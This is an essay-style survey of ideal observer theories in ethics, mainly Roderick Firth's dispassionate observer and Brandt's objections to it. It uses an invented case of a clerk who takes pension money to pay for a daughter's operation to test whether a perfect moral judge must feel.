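# Ideal Observer and Impartial Spectator Theories: Must the Perfect Moral Judge Feel?

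## What a theory of the perfect judge is meant to do

An ideal observer theory explains right and wrong through an imagined judge. In the usual version, an act is right if this judge would approve of it and wrong if the judge would disapprove. The judge, or ideal observer, has stated perfections, such as knowing all the facts and favouring no one involved. Most versions do not require that anyone like this exist. The idea goes back to two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, David Hume and Adam Smith, and its best-known modern defence is a 1952 paper by the American philosopher Roderick Firth. Hume's and Smith's judges come to share the feelings of the people they are judging, while Firth's observer is dispassionate. These theories disagree about whether a perfect moral judge would need feelings at all.

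In an invented case, a clerk takes £12,000 from a pension fund to pay for a daughter's operation, and the fund's 300 pensioners lose £40 each. The pensioners and the daughter may disagree about whether this was wrong and how much blame the clerk deserves, since each has a stake in the matter. A judge with nothing to gain or lose, who also knew what £40 meant to each pensioner and what would have happened without the operation, seems better placed to decide than any of them. The difficulty is to explain what being better placed means.

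### Meaning, correctness and evidence

Firth proposed that calling an act wrong *means* that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions, a view that Ben-Moshe uses as a foil in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. One advantage of the proposal is that it makes sense of moral argument. If "wrong" meant only "I disapprove", a pensioner who condemned the clerk and a nurse who defended the clerk would each be describing their own state of mind, and both could be telling the truth. If both are talking about the ideal observer, they contradict each other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*. An old argument of G. E. Moore's counts against the proposal. It seems sensible to grant that every informed and impartial observer would disapprove of the clerk, and still to wonder whether the clerk did wrong. That should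 not be possible if the two claims meant the same thing.

An ideal observer theory can avoid Moore's argument by making no claim about what moral words mean. Being H2O is what makes something water, even though "water" does not mean "H2O" and people used the word for centuries before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Likewise, an ideal observer's reactions could make moral judgments correct even if nobody has those reactions in mind when they say "wrong". According to Ben-Moshe, Richard Brandt used the observer mainly to supply a standard of correctness, and Ben-Moshe's own theory is meant to supply one too.

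Moral realists, who think that moral facts don't depend on anyone's reactions to them, can also use the judge. For them the clerk's act is already right or wrong, and the judge is more likely than the rest of us to notice which it is. Ben-Moshe prefers the view that the judge's reactions constitute the moral facts, but does not claim to have ruled out the realist version.

Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, also describes a moderate version that uses the observer's standpoint to explain what it is to investigate a moral question properly, without defining "right". Someone investigating the clerk would aim for impartiality, knowledge of the relevant facts, and an "affective awareness" of how things are for everyone involved, so feeling is already one of the aims. On any of these views, it seems hard to deny that it would be peculiar to keep condemning the clerk while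 believing that one would approve if one knew more and were less biased.

### The formula and its blanks

Philosophers call a theory response-dependent if it says that something has a moral property because a specified judge would respond to it in a specified way. The general form is:

*x is right if and only if, and because, judge S would have reaction R to x.*

Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, uses nearly the same formula for moral value and asks what should go in each of the three blanks. In the formula, x is the thing being judged, such as the taking of the money, the clerk's character or the resulting state of affairs. S is the judge and R is the reaction. (Some versions add a fourth blank for the circumstances, though these can also be included in the description of S.) The form alone guarantees very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*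 gives the example of a theory that fits the schema but on which the wrong actions are those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker early in the day.

Ideal observer theories differ from realism in what they take to explain rightness. As Kawall (2006) puts it in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, acts are right because of the attitude the observer would have; the observer does not merely pick out acts that were already right. By contrast, a shape is circular if and only if a perfect detector of circles would believe it circular, but that belief does not make it circular. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, draws the same distinction for theories of what is good for a person, where the relevant desires must ground the truth and not merely track it.

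Response-dependence theorists can distinguish an act's wrongness from the features that make it wrong. Asked why the clerk's act was wrong, most of us would mention the broken trust, or the 300 people who lost money without agreeing to it. Nobody would mention an imaginary observer, and a response-dependence theorist can agree with that. The observer disapproves of the broken trust, and the act's wrongness consists in the fact that it would draw that disapproval. This distinction also allows two people to share the concept of wrongness and disagree about whether the broken trust or the financial loss matters more.

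### Why the judge cannot simply be the one who gets it right

If we fill in S by saying that the judge always gets morality right, then the clerk's act is wrong because a judge who is never mistaken about wrongness would disapprove of it, and we know no more about the clerk than we did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives this as the reason the observer needs an independent description. For the same reason, the observer's perfect knowledge usually extends only to what Taliaferro calls nonmoral facts, meaning facts that one could know without thereby knowing whether the act was right. The observer in our case knows every pensioner's bank balance, the daughter's prognosis and whether the clerk could have borrowed the money, but this knowledge does not include the fact that the act was wrong.

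A theory can also become circular less obviously, by including virtue or wisdom among the observer's traits, since these are moral notions. Kawall considers an omniscient, virtuous observer and grants that the proposal would need a separate account of the virtues. Some critics make the same charge about impartiality because they consider it a moral ideal. Taliaferro replies that philosophers dispute whether impartiality is desirable, so it cannot be an obvious moral ideal. That reply seems weak, since a disputed ideal may still be a moral one. A better answer is to define impartiality without moral terms, as the moral philosopher Bernard Gert did. On his definition, a person is impartial towards a group in some respect if their conduct in that respect does not depend on which of its members benefit or suffer. Even a murderer could meet this definition in some respects, which suggests that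 impartiality in this sense is not a moral ideal.

Some philosophers accept this circularity. On fitting-attitude views, as Joshua Gert describes them in *Moral sentimentalism* (2015), the question is which reactions an act *merits*, and "merits" is already an evaluative word. Defenders of these views can still hope to show how our moral concepts are connected, but they give up on explaining morality in terms of something else.

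Those who keep that hope face the opposite problem of explaining why anyone should defer to a judge described without moral words. David Enoch has pressed a version of this question for two decades. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that defenders of response-dependence rarely let all our actual responses count and privilege some over others, and Enoch asks why. Changing a watch's batteries makes sense because there is a correct time, which fresh batteries help the watch to show. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if the judge's reactions make acts right or wrong, it is unclear why ignorance or fury would be a defect in the judge. Kawall (2013), an encyclopedia entry, explains the usual traits as ways of removing common human flaws, but Enoch is asking whether they are flaws at all.

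Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester would have them clean their palate between samples, make sure they were equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions make sense even though the tester has no correct favourite in mind, because they help the taster learn what eating each flavour is really like. The example gives good reason to require information and vivid imagination, since a judge should know what losing £40, or losing a daughter, would be like. It gives less reason to require impartiality, and none to require calm unless agitation gets in the way of taking in the facts. So a theorist who wants to give the judge a temperament, whether warm or cold, needs a separate reason for it, and that reason can't just be that such judges get it right.

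### Setting a standard without giving a method

The clerk's employer must decide what to do on Monday without being omniscient. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord has argued that such limits count against the ideal observer, because we lack both the knowledge and the psychological equipment to take up its position and cannot even guess how it would react. Kawall replies that these critics mistake a standard of rightness for a decision procedure, and quotes Cynthia Stark's remark that Firth nowhere recommends that people try to emulate the ideal observer in their reasoning. We need only a reliable way to work out how the observer would react, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without echolocating.

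The best way to approximate the ideal observer's verdict is often very different from imagining oneself omniscient. Marilyn Friedman recommends dialogue, because people's biases tend to be more visible to others than to themselves. A disciplinary panel might hear from some of the pensioners and from the clerk, exclude anyone with money in the fund, and wait a day before voting. If these steps bring its verdict closer to the observer's, an ideal observer theorist has good reason to recommend them. This answers the complaint about access only if we have reason to think the two verdicts do converge. Kawall's reasons for thinking so are strongest in familiar cases, where people can find out the relevant facts.

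The distinction matters for the question of feeling. If panels turned out to judge more consistently when they set their emotions aside, that would be a fact about human methods, and the standard they were trying to meet might still be the reaction of a judge full of sympathy. Likewise, people may need empathy to find out what the loss meant to the pensioners, but an observer who already knew everything would not need it for that purpose.

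### Informed, impartial, calm, unfeeling

In 1958 Kurt Baier described the moral point of view as that of an "independent, unbiased, impartial, objective, dispassionate, disinterested observer". These qualities differ more than the list may suggest. The trustees of the pension fund, meeting to discuss the clerk, could show the differences. One trustee is badly informed and believes that the pensioners lost £4 each. Another is informed but partial, having read every page of the accounts but wanting the clerk punished for the sake of a mother among the 300. A third has no connection with anyone involved but lacks calm, having found out about the loss ten minutes ago, and is too angry to follow the discussion.

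A trustee who feels nothing for the clerk, the daughter or the pensioners is bound to be calm, but may still be uninformed or partial. One can favour management in every dispute out of habit or policy, without warmth towards anybody. Calm does not require an absence of feeling, since a trustee may be sorry for the clerk and indignant for the pensioners and still read the accounts carefully. Brandt's ideal judge is calm and otherwise a normal person, which presumably means a person with emotions.

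"Dispassionate" can mean free of all emotion, or free only of emotion aimed at particular people. In the second sense, a dispassionate judge could still feel concern for whoever has lost money, but not a soft spot for a particular clerk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, M. C. Henberg complained that most procedural accounts of impartiality confuse it with being disinterested or impersonal, and so ultimately with indifference. Brandt doubted whether a purely disinterested being would support a moral system at all. Both objections apply to a judge who does not care what happens, but they have much less force against one who cares about everyone concerned and has no favourites.

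### What feeling has to do with each job

A theory's emotional profile is the set of feelings that it requires, permits or rules out in its judge. How much the profile matters depends on what the theory is meant to do.

If the judge's verdicts are only evidence of what is right, the judge needs to be reliable, and feelings matter only as far as they affect that reliability. People often find afterwards that jealousy or anger led them to misread a situation. But many philosophers think that emotions work somewhat like perceptions and make us aware of what is at stake. Gert mentions views on which our sentiments detect independent properties, much as our sense of warmth detects heat. On such views, nothing in principle favours a judge who feels, since a thermometer detects heat without feeling it. The practical problem is calibration, because it is hard to say what we would check a moral judge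 against, apart from the verdicts of other judges.

If the judge's reactions constitute rightness, reliability does not apply, because there is no prior truth to be reliable about. The judge must instead be capable of the right kind of reaction. On one such theory, an act is wrong if and only if, and because, the judge would resent it on behalf of those it harmed. An unfeeling judge never resents anything, so the theory would imply that neither the clerk nor any murderer did anything wrong. The theorist must either give the judge some feelings or define wrongness by a different reaction.

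Crispin Wright argued for treating the judge's reaction as a judgment or belief, which seems the obvious alternative to a feeling. But the explanation is circular if the judge believes that the clerk did *wrong*, because "wrong" is the word we set out to explain. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raised the further difficulty that if valuing something were only holding a belief about it, nothing in the concept of valuing would explain why it counts as being in favour of the thing. A preference or a choice might work better, if a being without emotions could have one. Firth described the reaction only as the kind of moral experience that we treat as evidence for our ethical judgments, and left open whether it is a feeling.

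Disagreement also has different implications if the judge's reactions constitute the moral facts. When two expert witnesses disagree about whether the clerk did wrong, at least one is mistaken. But if a theory says there is a moral fact only when all ideal observers react alike, and two of them disagree about the clerk's act, there is no fact about whether it was wrong. Feelings are a likely source of such disagreement, since one fully informed observer might be more moved by the daughter and another by the pensioners. A theory that lets its judge feel therefore needs a reason to expect those feelings to converge.

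If the theory is meant to say what moral words mean, the perfect judge's traits depend on our own standards for moral judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Firth examined the procedures that people actually regard as rational for settling ethical questions and inferred the observer's traits from them. We discount the verdict of a trustee who is too angry to listen. If we would also discount the verdict of a trustee who read the pensioners' letters and felt nothing, then some capacity for feeling belongs in the meaning of "wrong". The theory also raises a worry about motivation. Richard Joyce has suggested that the thought of an ideal observer's disapproval might leave someone as unmoved as the thought that drunken Vikings would jeer. On Ben-Moshe's view, the more remote the observer is from human sensibilities, the harder it is to see why its decisions should bind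 or move us.

The clerk's case also raises the question of how much blame is due. Disapproval alone does not answer it, because something in the judge's reaction has to vary by degree. A judge with feelings can feel stronger or weaker resentment, and sympathy with a frightened parent might reduce it without removing it. An unfeeling judge would need some other scale, perhaps the severity of the penalty it would choose, and then a reason for choosing one penalty over another.

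## Roderick Firth's dispassionate observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (usually dated 1952, but dated 1951 in some catalogues), Firth defines the moral judge as an ideal observer with six traits. The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, omnipercipient (able to imagine all the relevant facts vividly and at once), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, and otherwise a normal human being.

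Firth meant the resulting analysis of moral words to be absolutist. As Campbell explains the term, an absolutist analysis contains no words like "I" or "now", whose reference changes with the speaker, so "wrong" means the same thing whoever says it. The analysis is also dispositional, meaning that it concerns how an observer would react if there were one. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that these two features let Firth tie moral claims to a mind's reactions and still explain how people can genuinely disagree. Since 1955, however, Firth's critics have argued that ideal observers could react differently from one another.

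### How Firth found the traits

Firth took the ideal observer's traits from the way we already rate moral judges. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, describes the method as perfecting the attitude we expect of anyone who thinks seriously about a moral question. The traits have to be psychological, and Firth has to list them openly, so that they include no moral notions.

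Richard Brandt, Firth's main early critic, thought the resulting theory had advantages. In a 1955 passage that Kawall quotes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Brandt credits it with explaining why we want advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and why we give up opinions of our own that we trace to self-interest or lack of information. He also thought it explained why our feelings, especially our sympathies, are properly involved in moral reflection, which suggests that he took the theory's perfect judge to have feelings.

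The method can be no better than our habits of trusting and distrusting people. If most of us distrusted people without property, a survey of how we rate judges would presumably give us an ideal observer who owns property. By 1963 Brandt had turned against starting from ordinary moral language. In *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language* (Brandt, 1963), he proposed asking directly which attitudes people would have if they were in a normal frame of mind, made no logical mistakes and had all the relevant facts vividly before them. This proposal keeps much of Firth's observer but drops the claim that we are referring to such a person when we say "wrong".

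### Knowing and imagining everything

Firth required the observer to know every fact, because a judge can go wrong over one that nobody thought to check. According to Jaśtal, Firth saw no weaker condition that would guarantee that the observer had missed nothing relevant. Brandt objected that an omniscient being could never be surprised, disappointed or anxious, so its emotional life, and perhaps its moral reactions, would be unlike ours. In our case, the clerk took the money without knowing whether the daughter would live. An observer who has always known how everything turns out has never felt that uncertainty, and might misjudge how far it excuses a theft.

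Brandt suggested that the observer need only know the relevant facts, meaning those that could change its reaction. Firth answered that only someone who knew everything could say which facts those were, so Brandt was relying on a second, omniscient observer to inform the first. Suppose the daughter's surgeon would have waived the fee if anyone had asked. A judge who knows nothing about the surgeon can't tell that a relevant fact is missing. A judge with limited knowledge might also be wrong about how important certain facts were. Firth seems to be right here, although his reply doesn't address Brandt's point about anxiety.

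An omniscient observer knows the weather on a distant planet, and nothing in the theory rules out that this knowledge affects its view of a white lie. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* replies that nobody has given any reason to expect such a reaction, and that the people we most admire morally show no sign of caring about such things. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the observer resembles admirable people, and so far we have said only that it is omniscient.

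Omnipercipience matters because someone can know a fact without having it in mind. A trustee may know that 300 people lost £40 each and still be able to picture only the daughter. Firth's observer imagines every alternative open to the clerk, and all the consequences of each, at the same time. Jaśtal thinks this requires empathy, since the facts include how everyone felt, but warns that an observer who took on the clerk's dread, the daughter's pain and the irritation of 300 pensioners equally might have no reaction of its own left. If we limit its empathy to prevent this, it may miss something that matters.

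The danger seems smaller if we distinguish imagining a feeling from having it. A novelist can imagine a murderer's rage in detail and remain in a good mood. Firth's condition requires the observer to imagine feelings vividly, but not to share them. Hume and Smith think their judges do share the feelings they imagine, which is why those judges need some way of correcting them.

### Disinterested, without proper names

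Firth can't define an impartial judge as one who ignores irrelevant facts, because the observer's reactions are supposed to determine which facts are morally relevant. The definition would be circular, since it would explain impartiality by relevance and relevance by the reactions of an impartial judge.

Firth's way out is to define impartiality by the kinds of property that a judge responds to. Some properties are *essentially particular*, meaning that we can't define them without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this". Being eighty and living alone is a general property. Being Margaret's neighbour is an essentially particular one, and so is being my mother. As Jaśtal reports the definition, a person has a particular interest in something, *x*, if three conditions hold:

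- the person wants *x*;
- the person believes that *x* has some essentially particular property *P*; and
- the person would want *x* less, or not at all, without that belief.

Firth's disinterested observer has no particular interests. One trustee wants the clerk dismissed because the fund belongs to "my mother", and would stop wanting this on learning that it belonged to someone else's mother. That is a particular interest. Another trustee wants the clerk dismissed because the pensioners are old and mostly poor, and would want the same for any fund with such members. This interest is not particular, so a disinterested observer could have it.

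(The idea does double duty in the theory. Firth keeps words like "I" out of the meaning of "wrong", and keeps interests that depend on such words out of the observer's mind.)

Jonathan Harrison, a British philosopher who wrote on Firth's theory in 1956, raised a difficulty about the observer's consistency in 1971. He asked why the observer should treat two thefts alike if they are the same in every general respect and differ only in being separate acts. Harrison thought that this was a moral question. If so, then on Firth's theory only the observer's reactions can answer it, and Firth has answered it in advance by choosing an observer who can't react differently to the two thefts. F. C. Sharp, an earlier defender of a similar view, held that like cases require like judgments by definition. Jaśtal points out that Sharp offered no proof, and that philosophers went on arguing about the principle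 for decades.

Firth could fall back on the method. We do in fact disqualify judges who favour their own side for being their own, and the definition records this. The cost is that the theory then gives no independent support to impartiality. A pensioner who asked why relatives shouldn't count for more would learn only that the rest of us do not call people good judges when they reason that way. (David Enoch's question, why we should idealise in one direction and not another, comes up here too.)

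The definition also allows a good deal of prejudice. A trustee who despises all clerks, whoever they are, passes the test, because "clerk" is a general term and the trustee therefore has no particular interest. As Jaśtal notes, even if we accept that like cases call for like judgments, we can still ask whether every general feature of a case is relevant. Firth's best answer is probably that contempt for a whole class of people would not survive omnipercipience, since it is hard to keep despising clerks while vividly imagining what it is like to be each of them. That may well be true, but it is a psychological prediction and does not follow from the definition.

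### What "dispassionate" rules out

Some later accounts describe Firth's observer as having no feelings. For instance, *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, 2023) gives Firth's fourth trait as being "incapable of any emotional experience at all". The word "dispassionate" does suggest this, and anyone who knew the theory only through such a summary would think it required an unfeeling judge.

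Firth's own definition, which Jaśtal quotes in Polish translation, is much narrower. Under it, the ideal observer is dispassionate in that it can't experience particular emotions, meaning those such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred that are directed at particular individuals as such. The words "as such" extend to emotions the test that Firth had already applied to interests. Someone who is sorry for the clerk's daughter because she is nine years old and in pain would be equally sorry for any other child of nine in the same pain. The sorrow has a particular child as its object, but it doesn't depend on her being that child, so Firth's definition doesn't rule it out. The clerk, however, would not transfer a parent's love for her to another patient who matched her in every general respect, and Firth's observer can't feel anything like that love.

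So the observer may feel sorry for the daughter and indignant on behalf of the pensioners, provided that it would feel the same about anyone else in their position. It may even be angry with the clerk, if it is angry about the abuse of trust and would be just as angry with any other clerk who had done this. It can't be especially fond of this clerk, envy the family, or hold a grudge. As Firth understands "dispassionate", the term rules out the emotional causes of favouritism and very little else.

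Liu objects that being dispassionate does not make machines better reasoners, and that rejecting all intuition would be inflexible and would fit human moral psychology poorly. These are reasonable objections to an unfeeling judge, but they do not apply to the trait that Firth defined. Confusing that trait with a lack of feeling matters beyond the history of the subject, because proposals for moral advice software have borrowed the word "dispassionate" to describe an advantage of the software.

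### Consistent, and otherwise normal

In Liu's summary, consistency means that the observer always has exactly similar reactions to any given act. It doesn't approve of the clerk's act on Monday and disapprove of the same act on Tuesday just because its mood has changed. We fault human judges for this kind of wavering, so consistency belongs on the list by Firth's method.

It would be natural to also require similar reactions to similar acts, but any two acts, however similar, differ in at least one respect, as Liu notes, citing Harrison's 1956 paper. Suppose that another clerk takes £12,000 for a son's operation, from a fund with 299 members. If the observer condemns one clerk and excuses the other, it can always point to a difference. To call this inconsistent, we have to judge that the child's sex and the 300th pensioner are morally irrelevant, but we wanted the observer to make such judgments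 for us. Consistency in Firth's sense avoids the problem because it applies only to reactions to the same act, but we learn correspondingly little from it.

The last trait gives the observer ordinary human feelings. Apart from the perfections on the list, the observer has the psychology of a normal person. Jaśtal counts the capacity to respond emotionally among the essential features of such a person and treats it as the basis of the observer's moral judgments. The last trait applies only "in other respects", so it could not restore emotion if the fourth trait, "dispassionate", had ruled it out. But Firth's definition of "dispassionate" excludes very little. The observer can still feel pity, indignation, gratitude, horror at cruelty and admiration for courage, since these belong to normal human psychology and can occur without favouritism.

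Still, the theory relies heavily on the word "normal", which is vague. Jaśtal suspects that defenders of the theory mean the average person, considered apart from any culture or period, and doubts that such a fixed nature exists. The observer's other traits also make it harder for it to be normal. A normal adult has loved particular people, been let down by some of them, and usually learned about trust in the process. In the 1963 lecture Brandt suggested that certain attitudes may be inevitable in people whose past lives "included normal interactions with a family and other persons". Firth's observer can't have such interactions, because it can't feel anything for anyone in particular. We could suppose that it has the attitudes such a history produces without the history itself, but then we would no longer be describing what a normal person becomes when better informed.

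### What kind of reaction it is

Firth calls the observer's response an "ethically significant reaction", a term that leaves open whether it is a feeling. Jaśtal lists feelings, desires, approval, pleasure and pain among the reactions that theories of this type have used. Whether an unfeeling being could have the reaction depends on which of these we choose.

An unfeeling observer can't be indignant, but it might still have a desire or preference. An official might prefer that people keep the rules without feeling anything when they do, and perhaps an unfeeling observer could be against the clerk's act in the same way. But it is hard to say why it would be. Human preferences about other people's conduct seem to owe a lot to what we feel for those it affects, so without feelings the preference would need some other source. An act might also strike the observer as out of place, much as a wrong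 note strikes a musician, without any emotion. The theorist would then have to pick out this experience without calling it the experience of *wrongness*.

Firth doesn't need to settle any of this, because his observer is capable of emotion. Jaśtal even describes an emotional stance towards the situation as the observer's *only* connection with it. The observer takes no part in the events, and nothing that happens affects it.

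### Do love and compassion make a better judge?

Firth considered giving the observer virtues such as love and compassion, but decided against it. He thought this would involve no logical mistake and that such virtues may make someone a better person, but he was "not inclined to think that a man is necessarily a better moral judge" for having them (p. 341, quoted in Campbell). Their value to a judge seemed to him to lie in the closely related qualities of knowledge and disinterestedness. The observer already has both, so love and compassion would add nothing.

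Part of this is convincing. A compassionate trustee reads all 300 letters from the pensioners, including the dull ones, and notices that one pensioner seems to have been going without heating. Compassion also makes people think less about themselves, so the trustee spends less of the meeting worrying about the fund's reputation. Firth's observer is already omniscient and disinterested, so it doesn't need compassion for either purpose.

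But compassion also makes suffering count against whatever causes it. Two observers could both know everything about the daughter's illness, imagine her pain in full, and have no favourites. If one minded that she was in pain and the other was indifferent, they would still judge the clerk very differently.

Firth's defenders might deny that the second observer is possible. Pain is unpleasant, so anyone who imagines it accurately must imagine its unpleasantness, and perhaps nobody can do that fully and remain neutral. This argument has some force, since people who are indifferent to distant suffering often turn out not to have pictured it. But understanding how bad something is *for someone* still seems different from being against it. A successful swindler may know exactly how lonely a victim is and exploit it. Greed partly explains this, and Firth's observer has no greed. But removing the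 swindler's greed wouldn't guarantee concern for the victim, since the swindler might just lose interest.

A being who enjoyed everyone's suffering equally could have the first five of Firth's traits and still approve of cruelty. It would know all the facts and imagine them vividly, since that is how it would get its enjoyment. It would have no favourites and no personal hatreds, enjoy any child's pain as much as another's, and react the same way every time. Only the requirement that it be otherwise normal would keep it from counting as an ideal observer.

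Brandt, too, seems to have thought knowledge was not enough. In his 1963 lecture, he asked which moral rules a fully informed and rational person would want to see in people's consciences. For people of good will, he added the narrower question of which rules that person would want if they also had a "normal degree of altruism". Adding altruism would have little point if full and vivid knowledge already produced it.

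Firth was therefore probably right that compassion need not be a separate item on the list, but for a different reason from the one on page 341. The observer minds suffering because normal people do. (This may explain why later philosophers, including R. M. Hare, have associated Firth's observer with a benevolent one, a mistake Campbell corrects.) But normal people mind it to different degrees, and the six traits don't determine how much the observer should.

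### Could two ideal observers disagree?

Brandt's most serious objection in 1955 was that observers with all of Firth's traits might react differently to the same act. He appealed to studies by psychologists and anthropologists, which seemed to show that people from different cultures could agree on the facts, have no personal stake, and still differ over whether to approve. Firth replied that no such study could show this, because it would have to rule out ignorance, self-interest and failures to understand other people as explanations for the difference, and nobody has ever studied a person free of all three.

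Jaśtal considers the exchange a draw because we can't test the theory. When we try to work out how an ideal observer would react, we can only extend our own reactions. Calling it a draw seems slightly generous to Firth. The reply shows that the evidence doesn't refute convergence, but Firth's analysis refers to what *any* ideal observer would feel, so the theory needs a positive reason to expect ideal observers to agree.

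One possible source of disagreement is the fear of death, an example Jaśtal takes from the Polish philosopher W. Galewicz. A normal observer would fear both death and suffering, but people differ in how much suffering they would accept in order to go on living. No information seems to settle how much one should accept, and if we specify the amount, we make a moral decision for the observer. The same is true of how much risk it is willing to run, or how much it values a quiet life. On Jaśtal's reconstruction, Firth thought that fixing an observer's knowledge, imagination and impartiality also fixes everything else that affects its reactions. Any human being who was well enough informed, imaginative and impartial would fear death in the same appropriate way. Information does change some fears. People who think that a routine operation is likely to kill them usually worry less when they hear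 the real figures. But two people may understand the same figures perfectly and still differ about whether to have the operation.

In his 1963 lecture, Brandt tries with unusual care to show that full knowledge would remove at least one difference between people. Suppose someone would choose a concert over a dinner if both were tonight. Brandt argues that if the concert were next week instead, a fully informed person would not switch to the dinner just because it was sooner, leaving aside the drawbacks of waiting and the chance of dying first. A date has no quality of its own that could make an experience more attractive. People prefer the nearer good because they find the later one harder to imagine, or forget that they will be the ones enjoying it, and a fully informed person would do neither. It is logically possible for such a person to prefer the dinner merely because it is sooner, but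 Brandt thought it psychologically impossible.

If every moral difference were like this one, Firth would be right about convergence. Brandt suspected that there were many more such cases, but admitted that we know little about them and would need a systematic psychology to learn more. The clerk's case doesn't look like one of them. Two people may both imagine all 301 people with perfect clarity and still disagree about whether one child's life matters more than the 300 small losses and the breach of trust together.

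Brandt's alternative, in *Ethical Theory* (1959), starts with the attitudes and feelings that ordinary people actually have and sets aside only the defective ones. An attitude is "qualified" if it is impartial, informed and vivid, does not come from an abnormal state of mind such as rage, and fits with a consistent and general set of principles. This makes it easier to see how disagreement could survive, because two people might start with different attitudes that all pass these tests. According to Jaśtal, Brandt thought that Firth's analysis in practice always amounts to "If *I* were an ideal observer …", whatever Firth intended. On that reading, the pensioner and the nurse could both be right, but Firth insisted that we don't use moral words this way. He describes our usage well, but we might talk that way and still be mistaken about how much agreement is possible.

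The dispute resumed in the 1980s. Thomas Carson's 1984 version of the theory accepts that ideal observers may disagree. In 1988 Charles Taliaferro argued that there is no reason to suppose they would, as his later encyclopedia entry, *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, records. Carson's version is safer because it doesn't depend on convergence, but it gives up the claim that the pensioner and the nurse straightforwardly contradict each other, which made the theory attractive. Taliaferro's position is stronger if the observer has an affective awareness of everyone's point of view, as it does in the encyclopedia entry. Much of its reaction then comes from the people involved, who are the same for every observer, and less comes from its own temperament. However, each observer still has to combine those points of view into a single verdict, and two observers might do so differently. Differences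 in their fear of death and tolerance of risk seem reason enough to expect that they sometimes would.

### A passionate judge

Harrison suggested replacing Firth's observer with Ideal Moral Reaction Theory, on which the being that produces the reaction must be dispassionate. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the being should instead be passionate, because this provides motivation for action and places ethical decisions within human grasp.

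Motivation is a problem for theories of this kind, but it's not obvious that the observer's passions solve it. An ideal observer only observes, so it doesn't need to be motivated to do anything, whereas the clerk, the trustees and the rest of us do. If I don't care what an imaginary calm person would think of my conduct, I may not care what an imaginary upset one would think either. Brandt drew a useful distinction here with the example of an alcoholic who believes it is irrational to take another drink and takes it anyway. Brandt said such a person needs medical advice, sympathy or exhortation, and has no use for a further argument about what is rational. To make motivation part of the standard itself, Rankin would also need to claim that nothing can be morally right unless people are in some way drawn to it.

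A better argument, close to Rankin's, is that we can be moved by the reactions of someone whose concerns we recognise. If the observer is angry about the broken trust, a pensioner can agree with its anger and the clerk can feel ashamed. A bare verdict gives them much less to respond to. A passionate observer may also be easier to understand, since we can ask ourselves how we would feel. Hume's general point of view is well suited to answering how far humans can know such a being's reactions at all.

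Rankin's case depends on which passions Rankin wants the judge to have. If they include jealousy and personal devotion, the judge is likely to be partial, and we lose the main reason for consulting it. If they include only feelings that the judge would have for anyone in the same position, Firth's observer already has them. So Rankin's case is an objection to a judge without feelings, but not to Firth's observer, which has some.

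### The clerk before Firth's observer

The observer starts with all the facts. It knows the daughter's chances with and without the operation, which of the 300 pensioners went without something because of the missing £40 and which never noticed, and what the surgeon would have said if the clerk had asked about the fee. It imagines all of this vividly. It is not related to anybody and holds no grudges. These traits are already enough to set aside many verdicts that real people might give.

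The observer can be impartial without condemning the clerk for being partial. Kawall, drawing on Cynthia Stark, points out that an impartial and omniscient observer might approve when people favour those they love. It can't love the daughter, but it can think well of parents who put their children first, provided it thinks this of all parents. So the fact that a disinterested person would not have stolen for this child doesn't alone show that the clerk did wrong.

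The six traits do not settle whether an ideal observer would approve. One ideal observer, a normal person with a strong horror of early death, cares most about the child and approves. Another, equally normal, reacts more strongly to abuses of trust and disapproves. Neither has made a mistake that any of the traits would correct. If both are possible, then on Firth's analysis the act was neither right nor wrong. We could decide between them by adding a trait, such as a particular degree of compassion or a particular respect for property, but we would need a reason for choosing that trait. Most reasons that come to mind, such as that a child's life matters more than £40, are moral views about the case.

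The observer does somewhat better on blame. Kawall distinguishes the right act from the act that is justified given what the agent could have known, and ties blame to the second. Suppose the observer disapproves of the theft because the surgeon would have waived the fee. A clerk who had asked the hospital and received a misleading answer might have acted wrongly but deserve little blame, while a clerk who never asked would deserve more. An omniscient observer can tell these clerks apart without needing any particular feeling.

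How much more blame is deserved is a separate question. In the 1963 lecture Brandt treats blameworthiness as a question about policy, about which attitude people with a normal degree of altruism would rationally adopt towards those who break the rules. The trustees could then compare dismissal with repayment by instalments, or with prison, without measuring anyone's indignation. But the answer depends on how much altruism is normal and how it is divided between a frightened parent and 300 people who had trusted the fund with their savings.

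## David Hume's general point of view

Firth allowed the observer feelings but left open whether its verdict was itself a feeling. David Hume thought that without feelings we couldn't tell virtue from vice. He argued this in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) and again in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), which scholars call the second Enquiry. He also knew that our feelings favour the people close to us. The general point of view is the standpoint we take up to correct for this.

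### How a character trait causes approval

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume argues that an act matters morally only as a sign of some lasting trait in a person's character. The missing £12,000 is therefore evidence about the clerk, who may be dishonest, devoted to a child, or both. A theft that came from no settled disposition would have no moral significance, a conclusion the pensioners might reject.

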